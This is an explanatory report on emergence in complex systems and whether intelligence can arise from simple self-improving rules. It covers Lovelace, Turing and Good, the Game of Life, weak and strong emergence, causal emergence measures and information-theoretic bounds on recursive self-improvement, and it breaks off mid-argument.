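# Emergence in complex systems and whether intelligence can arise from simple self-improving rules

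## Can a program come to do what nobody built into it?

A system shows emergence when it has properties that its parts lack and that one can describe without tracking every part. A traffic jam, for example, can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Emergence matters to artificial intelligence because engineers no longer write out most of what an AI system does. They set up a fairly simple procedure by which the system gets better at some task, run it for a long time, and find that the result can do things nobody wrote into it. How far such a process can go, and whether intelligence can arise from simple self-improving rules, is an old question, and people raised a version of it before there was a working computer to test it on.

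In the early 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She thought people had to find the method themselves, and the engine could then use it to work out answers nobody knew yet. As an example, she set out the steps by which it could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears throughout mathematical analysis.

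Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the universal computer, gave several replies to Lovelace, some better than others. One was that Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other machine that works in discrete steps. So if any such machine can originate something, Babbage's could have too, and Lovelace had no evidence either way. That is correct, but it doesn't show that any machine can originate something. Turing answered the complaint that machines never do anything "really new" by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from something he was taught.

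Turing's best-known reply is that machines surprised him all the time, because he calculated in a hurry, guessed, for example, that two voltages should be equal, and was often wrong. He expected critics to say that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine, which is a fair point. His stronger argument is that the objection rests on a mistaken assumption that once a fact is before the mind, all its consequences arrive with it. A programmer may know a program's rules and still have to run it to learn what they lead to. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one.

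Turing's last reply seems the most forward-looking. If people teach a machine as they would a child, instead of writing out its behaviour, its teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on ...". A machine that learns seems paradoxical, since a machine's rules of operation are fixed. Turing answered that the rules for learning are fixed, while the rules that change are more modest, short-lived ones, and he drew a parallel with the United States Constitution. Lovelace's remark still holds for the fixed rules, which somebody did write, but it seems odd when applied to whatever the machine has learned.

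*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes a later proposal, the "Lovelace Test". A machine passes if it produces an output by a process that it could repeat but its designer cannot explain. But a reproducible bug in a large program can meet the same condition.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under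 control".

Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* how machines could design increasingly intelligent successors. A machine more intelligent than people can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself, and by similar reasoning so can its successor. Good wrongly expected this within the twentieth century, but his error about the date does not affect the argument. Lovelace's remark would count against it if she meant that a machine can only carry out methods people already have, because then no machine could find a design beyond its designers. Good clearly thought machines could find such designs. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and of the later ones he wrote "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

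The argument still has a gap. As Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a change to a system is an improvement only relative to some criterion, and a machine can produce endless variants of itself without finding a better one. Something has to identify the better variants, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a game score, an experiment or a judge. This report calls anything that does this a verifier. Recursive self-improvement, the process Good had in mind, needs a verifier that keeps working as the system changes, and each improvement must make the system better at finding the next. Growth models address whether the process then speeds up or slows to a stop.

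### How a trained system gets its abilities

Good was right about the neural circuitry, at least for today's systems. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and switches on when the total exceeds 1.5. If both weights are 1, it switches on only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If both weights are 2, it switches on when either input is 1, so it computes "or", even though the code is the same. Large networks have billions of weights, and their values almost entirely determine what the network can do.

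Training sets those values. The engineers choose a training objective, a score that measures how well the network is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the score. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of a network that learns from images. Its first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. No engineer coded the edge detectors; they developed during training because they improved the score.

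A language model is a network trained to predict text. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an immense amount of text and then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. A program choosing between two buttons, one of which earns a point, would start by pressing at random and end by pressing mostly the one that earns the point. Turing outlined the same scheme, with rewards and punishments, in 1950. He used it to teach a machine a few things, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

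Researchers test a trained system's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. A model that solves 400 of 500 algebra problems scores 80%. The score means less if the problems and their answers were in the training data, which is hard to rule out when the data includes text from across the internet.

### Three senses of "not specified"

People can mean different things when they say that an AI system has an ability nobody built into it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined emergent behaviour as acting in ways "not explicitly programmed or intended" by developers or users, which combines two ideas, being unprogrammed and being unintended. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe a use of "emergent" that covers every ability a model develops implicitly while learning to predict text. Rogers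 and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, count at least four uses, two of which are opposites. This section distinguishes three senses.

An ability is *unwritten* if no programmer coded it. If a network learns to recognise faces from labelled photographs of them, that ability is unwritten, but it is also what the network was trained to do and what the engineers expected.

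An ability is *untargeted* if no training objective was meant to produce it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model's security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This is understandable, since learning how code works involves learning a good deal about how it breaks.

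An ability is *unpredicted* if no designer foresaw it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its input. Rogers and Luccioni quote a description of this ability as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise", so it was both untargeted and unpredicted.

A behavior can fit some of these senses and not others, though. Good noticed that a chess program might look imaginative even to its own programmer. If someone writes such a program by hand, with winning as its stated aim, and it plays a strong move the programmer didn't expect, the move is unpredicted but neither unwritten nor untargeted. Or suppose engineers add ordinary code to a language model that sends every arithmetic problem to a calculator. The combined system can now multiply long numbers. A programmer wrote that ability and everybody foresaw it,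 but no training objective targeted it. ChatGPT's tendency to produce plausible-looking (often illegal) chess moves is unwritten and untargeted, but Rogers and Luccioni think anyone should have expected it, given how many chess transcripts are on the web.

That last example illustrates their main objection. The claim that the training objective did not specify an ability is much weaker than the claim that nothing in the training data could have taught it. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no study that had established the stronger claim, nor of a method for doing so. In their view, much of the talk of emergence describes developers finding out what is on the web.

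Whether a program can come to do what nobody built into it depends on what "built in" means. If it means written by a programmer, the answer is yes, as any trained network shows. If it means targeted by the training objective, the answer is also yes, though the program may have learned the ability from its data. Programs also develop abilities that nobody predicted. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that a model's average prediction error follows fairly regular trends as developers add data and computing power, but that the particular tasks it will be able to do remain hard to forecast. Whether an ability is predictable depends partly on the forecasters, however, since a better forecasting method can make it predictable without any change to the model's weights.

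### Counting what goes in and what comes out

A quantitative version of Lovelace's point is that a program cannot give out more information than somebody put in. Checking this requires a unit of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty bits single out one item among about a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Turing reasoned in this way when he remarked that, if a teacher has no other channel to the pupil, the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, which is why he wanted other channels.

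Shannon entropy, named after the American mathematician Claude Shannon, is the average number of bits that each output of a source carries. If the possible outputs have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …).

A fair coin gives 1 bit of information per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits, because you would have guessed most of the flips correctly, and a good compression scheme could store a million of them in roughly 470,000 bits. A coin with two heads gives none. The penalty in a language model's training comes from the same formula. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one quarter, the penalty is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. Once training has raised that probability to one half, the penalty is 1 bit.

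Entropy describes a source with given probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object and is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, however long the program runs. A string of a million alternating digits, 010101 and so on, is half zeros and half ones, so counting digits alone would give an estimate of one bit per digit, the same as for the fair coin. But a program that prints "01" half a million times produces the whole string, and it needs perhaps a few hundred bits.

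Almost certainly no program much shorter than a record of a million fair coin flips will print that record. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, and each program prints at most one record. So fewer than one record in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly for every object, but any program that prints an object gives an upper limit, because the object's complexity is no greater than that program's length (the choice of programming language shifts the figure by at most a fixed amount). Even so, the comparison of the two strings matters for Lovelace's point. A million digits can come from one short line, so the size of an output is a poor guide to how much anybody put in.

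### What counts as intelligence

Good's argument also depends on intelligence being comparable between systems, as Chalmers observes, and not everyone accepts this. A workable definition of intelligence is the ability to solve new problems across many domains. The problems must be new so that stored answers don't count. Good worried about this in chess, where a program might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, giving 1,440 different starting positions, so that memorising openings would be useless but the general principles of the game would stay the same.

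On a rival view, solving problems, however many and however new, is not enough for intelligence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but nobody calls it intelligent. A gifted mathematician is often rather bad at arithmetic but can cover a great deal with a few ideas that carry over by analogy from one field to another. For them, intelligence means solving problems quickly, with few resources and compact concepts, which they sum up as "less is more". They argue that language models have at best shown capability, achieved through enormous numbers of weights and a great deal of energy. Refuting this would take evidence that a system works economically inside, rather than a list of feats, because they already expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed human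 ones, as those of calculators did long ago.

Chalmers, by contrast, stipulates for the sake of argument that behaviour alone measures intelligence, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever was going on inside them. That seems the right choice for studying the intelligence explosion, since a machine that designs better machines by brute force has still designed them. Efficiency still matters, however, because each new machine has to be affordable to build and run. Good also recognised this. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive, and he devoted much of his paper to the idea that meaning, in brains and in machines, is a way of economising on what they must store and handle.

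## What makes a property emergent

A piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines emergent properties by this kind of novelty, in which the whole has a property that its parts lack. Others have proposed many other characteristics, including unpredictability, irreducibility and sudden change, but McKenzie thinks nobody has shown that any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

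Requiring only that a property be novel rules out very little. The philosopher Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a circle, which has a shape although the points on it do not. But anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can immediately work out that they form a circle. Most people who call a property emergent mean more than that it is novel. The additional requirement is easiest to see in a system whose laws fit into two sentences.

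### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life at the end of the 1960s. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update in steps by one fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on the cells near it. In Life, every cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. The starting pattern therefore determines every later one.

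Small patterns are easy to work out by hand. In a two-by-two block of live cells, each cell has three live neighbours, so the block stays as it is forever. In a row of three, the end cells have one live neighbour each and die, the middle cell survives, and the dead cells just above and below the middle come alive, so the row flips between horizontal and vertical. The glider has five live cells:

```
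step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

At every step two cells die, two come alive and three survive. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. The cells don't move and the rules contain nothing about motion, but the pattern travels diagonally across the grid until something gets in its way. Other patterns, called glider guns, produce new gliders at regular intervals, and patterns called eaters destroy gliders that hit them.

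### From simple rules to universal computers

Most simple rules produce nothing so interesting. In the early 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied automata with a single row of cells. In the simplest of them, a cell's next state depends on three cells, itself and the neighbour on each side. Three cells can be live or dead in eight combinations, and a rule fixes an outcome for each, so there are 2^8, or 256, such rules. Wolfram ran many automata from random starts and sorted their behaviour into four classes. In class 1 the row soon becomes uniform. In class 2 it settles into separate patterns that stand still or repeat. In class 3 it keeps changing in a way that looks random. In class 4, which lies somewhere between order and disorder, local structures form, travel and collide, and the row can take a very long time to settle.

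Life belongs in class 4, but small changes to its rules can move it to another class. Bedau gives two examples. If a live cell needs exactly three live neighbours to survive, every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few small patterns that stand still or blink, which is class 2 behaviour. If a cell needs exactly two live neighbours, both to survive and to come alive, a random-looking pattern spreads over the whole grid from almost any start, as in class 3. Wolfram sorted rules by eye, and the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. Karel Culik and Sheng Yu later proved that, for a formal version of the scheme, no algorithm can assign every rule to its class.

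Class 4 matters because travelling structures can carry signals. In Life, a stream of gliders can represent a string of bits, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. A gun can fire a steady stream of gliders across the path of an incoming stream, timed so that any two gliders that meet destroy each other. The gun's gliders then get through only where the incoming stream has gaps, so the output has a 1 wherever the input had a 0, which computes "not". Other arrangements compute "and" and "or", and Conway proved that enough of them, suitably placed, make a universal computer, one that can run any program.

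Rule 110, one of Wolfram's 256 rules, is also universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Matthew Cook published a proof of this in 2004. Under the rule, a cell is live at the next step unless it and its two neighbors are all alike or only the left neighbor is live.

Universality concerns what such rules will do if someone sets up the right starting pattern, and it does not make that pattern appear. So even if Life can "model every precisely definable aspect of the real world", as the writer William Poundstone claimed in a passage Bedau quotes, it doesn't follow that such rules will sooner or later produce anything, including intelligence. Bedau shows a run of Life from a random start. After many hundreds of steps, it has left over sixty still or blinking patterns and a few gliders moving off into the distance, but no logic gates or computers.

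The best-known glider gun fits in a box of 36 by 9 cells, or 324 in all. If each cell starts live or dead with equal probability, the chance that a given box contains exactly that gun is 1 in 2^324, or about 1 in 3 × 10^97. A gun can also form from other debris, so the true odds are better, but a computer needs a great many guns in exact positions. An infinite random grid would contain a computer somewhere, as it would every other finite pattern, but too far away to be useful. Rule 110 has the same limitation, since Cook's proof relies on a carefully chosen pattern that repeats forever on both sides. The program has to come from a person who arranges the cells or from a process that can find good arrangements, such as selection or training.

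### Weak emergence

Some questions about Life have quick answers. A glider gun adds five live cells every time it fires, so a grid with an undisturbed gun will keep filling up forever. The R pentomino, five live cells in a shape a bit like the letter R, throws out gliders and debris in all directions, and people had to run it to find out whether it would ever stop growing. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and apart from the escaped gliders, what remains occupies a region of 51 by 109 cells.

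Bedau calls a property of a whole weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts, but only by simulation, which means working through what every part does at every step. Some systems allow a shortcut. If a planet orbits a star with nothing else nearby, a formula gives its position at any date without anyone having to work through the days in between. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, meaning that no calculation reaches the answer in essentially fewer steps than the system itself takes. Even a very fast calculator would then have to simulate the system. Bedau imagines one many orders of magnitude faster than any person, which would seem to give the fate of the R pentomino instantly but would still have gone through every step. Turing made much the same point in his reply to Lovelace.

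Experience with a system doesn't remove the need to simulate it. Anyone who has watched the variant of Life in which everything collapses can predict that the next random start will collapse too, but they have to run it to learn exactly which still and blinking patterns it will leave behind.

It is less clear than these examples suggest how many systems are truly irreducible. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Because Life can run any program, no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever produce some other given pattern. Particular patterns can still have shortcuts. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm, from the 1980s, stores and reuses the outcomes of blocks of cells, and with very regular patterns it can jump billions of steps ahead for a tiny fraction of the work of simulating each step. Bedau's definition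 depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has discovered them, so calling the fate of the R pentomino weakly emergent assumes that no shortcut exists. That seems likely, but nobody has proved it. Bedau also accepts that properties fall on a spectrum, with no sharp line between those that need simulation and those that don't.

### Strong emergence

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergent" in 1875 and contrasted emergent effects with "resultant" ones, which come from addition. For example, the weight of a whole is the sum of the weights of its parts. John Stuart Mill had drawn a similar line in 1843, with chemistry as his main example. Zinc reacts with hydrogen chloride to make zinc chloride, which has properties that neither ingredient has.

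The philosopher C. D. Broad gave the idea its most developed form in 1925. He held that the characteristic properties of some wholes cannot, "even in theory", be deduced from the most complete knowledge of their parts, whether in isolation or in other wholes. The parts and their arrangement still determine the whole's properties, but through extra basic laws that can be discovered only by studying such wholes. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knows the entire structure of the physical world and can perform any calculation. He argued that even this being could not predict what it is like to see blue.

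Broad thought the behaviour of chemical compounds was also emergent in this sense, though he allowed that a later discovery might prove him wrong. Quantum mechanics soon did, by explaining chemical bonding in the late 1920s.

The philosopher David Chalmers drew the modern distinction between strong and weak emergence in 2006. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if low-level facts determine it but truths about it cannot be deduced from low-level truths, even in principle. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the low-level rules. By this definition, the patterns in Life are weakly emergent because they are surprising but deducible. His definition of weak emergence is broader than Bedau's, since a surprising pattern can qualify even if there is a shortcut to deriving it. Chalmers's candidate for strong emergence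 is conscious experience.

Outside the dispute about consciousness, the case for strong emergence is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that strong emergence would not contradict physics, because the basic equations take forces or energies as inputs and could accommodate another one. But a force that appears only when matter has a certain arrangement should show up in measurements, and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin concluded in 1992 that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such forces. Strong emergence is impossible in Life, because the rules already determine the state of every cell, so an extra law could have no effect. The same is true of the output of any computer program, including one that has learned or rewritten itself. If such a program becomes intelligent in the sense of solving new problems, that ability is at most weakly emergent.

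In his 1972 article *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern everything, though the title can sound like a defence of Broad. He denied that people who know those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world. Many of his examples involve symmetry. An ammonia molecule flips between two mirror-image forms tens of billions of times a second, so over time it is as symmetrical as the laws that govern it. A large sugar molecule stays in one form, and the laws do not determine which. Krakauer and colleagues take the article's argument to be that at larger scales matter loses the symmetry of the laws, the laws stop being informative, and scientists need new and coarser models.

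### Whether higher levels cause anything

In Conway's Game of Life, two gliders that meet at right angles can destroy each other. But the rules already determine each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its neighbors, so the gliders seem to have no additional effect of their own.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into a general argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, it starts from five claims that many people want to accept together: higher-level properties depend on lower-level ones, they are real, they have effects, they are distinct from the lower-level properties, and every physical effect has a purely physical cause. Suppose thirst causes a hand to reach for a glass. The movement is a physical effect, so some physical state of the brain is enough to cause it. If thirst is a distinct cause, the movement has two causes, each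 sufficient without the other, as when two independently thrown rocks hit a target at the same moment. Such coincidences can happen occasionally, but Kim found it implausible that one happens every time anyone acts. He concluded that thirst is not distinct from the physical state.

Some philosophers reply that this particular episode of thirst is identical to this particular brain state, so the movement has a single cause, even though thirst in general is not identical to any one type of brain state. Others argue that the thirst explains the movement better than the exact brain state does, because the thirst made the difference. If the person's neurons had been in a slightly different state, the person would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass. Strong emergentists typically deny that physical effects always have purely physical causes, so they need the evidence that McLaughlin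 could not find.

Bedau replies that the causal powers of a weakly emergent thing consist of the powers of its parts acting together, so no second cause competes with the first. This seems right for gliders. A glider is five live cells in a certain arrangement, and saying that it destroyed another glider is shorthand for what those cells did. The computer scientist Aaronson takes the same view of himself in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He sees no contradiction between the fact that he scratched his nose because it itched and the fact that his nose consists of particles that obey the laws of physics.

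### Describing less and still predicting

Even if higher-level descriptions add no new causes, some are much better than others. Krakauer and colleagues propose that a claim of emergence must, at minimum, identify a coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few summary variables. The summary variables must then keep predicting what the system does without the details. For example, following a liquid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The test does not require the new behaviour to appear suddenly or to surprise anyone.

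The glider passes this test because you can predict its future from its position, its direction and which of its four shapes it currently has. After 4,000 steps, the glider in the diagram will be 1,000 cells lower and 1,000 cells to the right, and you can work this out without applying the rules 4,000 times. The prediction fails if something is in the way, because the result of a collision depends on exactly how the cells line up.

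This test requires a shortcut for predicting what a system will do, while Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exist, so the two give nearly opposite results in Life. Working through four steps of a lone glider is enough to predict everything it will ever do, so by Bedau's standard its position after 4,000 steps is hardly emergent. The fate of the R pentomino is a model case of weak emergence, but nobody has a short list of summary variables that predicts it.

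A system can be irreducible in its details and still predictable in outline. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this for one-dimensional cellular automata in 2006. They grouped cells into blocks, kept only some of the information about each block, and looked for a simpler automaton that reproduced the blocks' behavior. They found such coarse-grainings in all four of Wolfram's classes, even for some rules that are universal and therefore have no general shortcut at the level of single cells. The pressure of a gas is similarly easy to predict, even though nobody can say where a given molecule will be in a minute.

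Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, large numbers of simple, similar parts generate order by following simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed, trained or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes in structure from a complicated environment, and each of its parts may change separately in the process. Organisms, economies and trained neural networks are examples. Gliders are clearly knowledge-out, since they appear in Life from random starts, but a working computer in Life is not, because a designer supplied its structure.

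Krakauer and colleagues think that impressive behaviour is weak evidence of emergence in knowledge-in systems, because such a system may have picked up its abilities piece by piece and have nothing inside it that works like a coarse-graining. They therefore want evidence about its internal workings, particularly for language models.

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the word "emergent" explains nothing. The claim that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing is just as informative without the word. Replacing it with "magical" would not change anybody's predictions either. He had no objection to saying that something emerges from its parts if a specific account of how it does so comes next.

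This is a fair criticism of how people often use the word. The diagram of the glider's four steps explains why it moves, and calling the glider emergent adds nothing to that explanation. But the definitions above are meant to classify things, and a classification can be wrong. Broad's claim that no one would ever derive the behaviour of compounds from that of their parts was wrong, because someone later did. Anyone who claims a coarse-graining has to name its variables, and others can check whether they predict anything. The criticism does count against anyone who expects a system to become intelligent once it is large enough or has run for long enough, and whose only reason is that intelligence is emergent.

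### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to put a number on how much better a coarse description can be. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a quantity called effective information, which is how much one learns about a system's next state from knowing which state somebody has just put it in. To find it, put the system into each of its possible states equally often and record what comes next. Then, in bits,

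EI = (entropy of the next state) − (average entropy of the next state when one knows the state that came before).

The score is high when each state leads reliably to a successor of its own. It drops if the successors are random or if many states lead to the same one.

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with equal probability, and from D it stays at D. If it is equally likely to start in each state, each state is also equally likely to come next, so the entropy of the next state is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Once the starting state is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for A, B or C and zero for D, which averages ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

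Merging A, B and C into one state, {ABC}, leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. If each is the starting state half the time, the next state has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the starting state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than in the finer description, the same gain that *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) reports for an example of this type. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence.

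The two-state description scores higher because it uses all of its 1-bit capacity, while the four-state description uses much of its 2-bit capacity to distinguish between A, B and C, which makes no difference to what follows. Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code getting a message through a noisy channel. With seven interchangeable states instead of three, the detailed description scores only about 0.54 bits. Its score falls towards zero as the number of interchangeable states grows, while the two-state description stays at 1 bit.

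A system doesn't have to be random for this to work. Hoel describes a fully deterministic network of six logic gates in which many states share a successor. A suitable grouping raises the network's score from 2.43 bits to 3. Many states in Life also share a successor. For example, an empty grid and a grid with a single live cell both lead to an empty grid.

Hoel's theory offers an answer to Kim, because by this measure the higher level can have more causal power than the lower one. Aaronson thinks the whole result comes from how Hoel weights the starting states. In the four-state description, each state gets a quarter of the starts, so A, B and C together get three quarters. In the two-state description, {ABC} gets only half. With the original weights, the two-state description scores 0.81 bits, the entropy of a three-quarters to one-quarter split, which is the same as the four-state description's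 score. Conversely, if D gets half of the starts in the four-state description, that description also scores 1 bit. With matching weights, the coarse description can never score higher, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one from it.

Hoel defends the equal weights by arguing that causation concerns what follows when somebody puts a system into a state, however often the system would have reached that state by itself. His *a primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, compares the weights to those in an A/B test, where an experimenter assigns the options at random. He also points out that nobody studying a light switch would weight its positions by the number of atoms involved. That is a good reason to use equal weights when studying a switch, but an answer to Kim has to show that the detailed description leaves out some cause, and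 the choice of weights cannot show this.

A separate objection, from Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* (2022), is that maximising effective information can merge states with quite different effects, which the theory then averages over. They compare this to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid. If one kind protects the heart and the other harms it, the effect of raising someone's total cholesterol depends on which kind went up, and an average of the two effects describes neither. They consider the equal weighting inside each merged state "entirely ad hoc". *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later versions of the theory that also require the coarse states to predict the detailed states to a set accuracy.

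Other measures of causation show the effect too. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel tested more than a dozen on a simple model system. All gave higher values at the coarse scale when the detailed transitions were uncertain enough, and effective information was the most conservative measure.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) rebuilds the theory on two components that these measures share. Sufficiency is how likely the effect is given the cause, and necessity is how unlikely the effect would be without it. In the version that uses entropy, the new score is the old one divided by its maximum, which is log₂ n for n states. The four-state description scores 0.81 ÷ 2, or 0.41, and the two-state description scores 1. Merging only A and B gives 0.58. The original theory would have selected only the two-state description, while the revision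 counts the gain from each merger, 0.17 for the first and 0.42 for the second. The higher level therefore no longer excludes the lower one, which Hoel considers a more graceful way to handle Kim's problem.

He still recommends equal weights, but says that the revised theory does not depend on them. The four-state example supports this. With the original weights, the two-state description scores 0.81 and the four-state description scores 0.41. However, both descriptions now carry the same 0.81 bits, and the scores differ only because this figure is divided by 1 for the two-state description and by 2 for the four-state one. So the revised score measures how little of a description is wasted, which is useful to know but is not evidence of a cause that the detailed description misses.

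Hoel grants that causal emergence vanishes in a system where every state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. If fundamental physics is like that, a complete description of the universe would show no causal emergence. He replies that nobody could intervene from outside in a model of the entire universe, so the notion of causation would disappear from it anyway.

The measure is also hard to use, because somebody has to find the best grouping. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the revised theory to every possible grouping of a system's states and find that usually only a small subset of them contributes anything. But eight states allow 4,140 groupings, and a three-by-three patch of Life has 512 states. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a rival measure that is defined without a grouping,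 though the practical method for applying it needs somebody to suggest a summary variable first.

Dewhurst (2020) argues in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that effective information supports only weak emergence. Merging states A, B and C into {ABC} changes only how people describe the system, and nobody can put the system into {ABC} without putting it into A, B or C. He still thinks the measure is valuable, and connects it with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls real patterns, which are regularities that a coarse description captures more efficiently than a complete record. Whether a description does this is an objective matter. In the four-state system, grouping the states as {ABC} and D gives 1 bit of effective information, while {AB} and {CD} gives only 0.08 bits.

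## Where the information comes from when simple rules produce complex results

To send somebody the ten-thousandth step of a run of the Game of Life, you don't have to send the grid. You can send the rules, the starting pattern and the number 10,000, and the other person can work out the rest. So even if the grid fills with gliders and guns along the way, its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) hardly rises. The same reasoning works for any fixed procedure. If f turns x into f(x), then

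K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K(x) is the complexity of the input, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the procedure, and c is the small fixed cost of an instruction to apply one to the other.

Shannon entropy obeys a stricter rule, H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). A roll of a fair die carries log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Reporting only whether the roll was odd or even cuts this to 1 bit, and no way of rewriting the result can raise it above 2.58. A related theorem, the data-processing inequality, deals with information about something in particular. Suppose W is the number plate of a passing car, X is a blurred photograph of it, and Y is a sharpened version of the photograph. Then

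I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the blur leaves two plates equally likely, software that works only from the photograph cannot tell which is right, however crisp a picture it produces.

These theorems make Lovelace's remark a serious objection. If a fixed procedure can add no more information than its own length, a program seems unable to improve itself much without outside help.

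### Mahoney's bound

The programmer Matt Mahoney worked out what the objection implies for self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents had neither an external fitness function to select among their random changes nor outside information about how to improve. In a later message, which Denis (2008) quotes in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney added that the agents must know the goal and be able to test their own progress towards it. Evolution, human education and machine learning do not meet this standard.

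*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises Mahoney's definitions. A goal is a function that gives every possible output a score. One program improves on another if, roughly, its output at some point scores higher and the other program never overtakes it after that. A recursive self-improver is a program that outputs an improved version of itself, which outputs a further improved version, and so on forever.

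Anyone who has version 1 and the number n can regenerate version n. They run version 1 to get version 2, run that to get version 3, and stop when they reach n. So

K(version n) ≤ K(version 1) + log₂ n + a small overhead.

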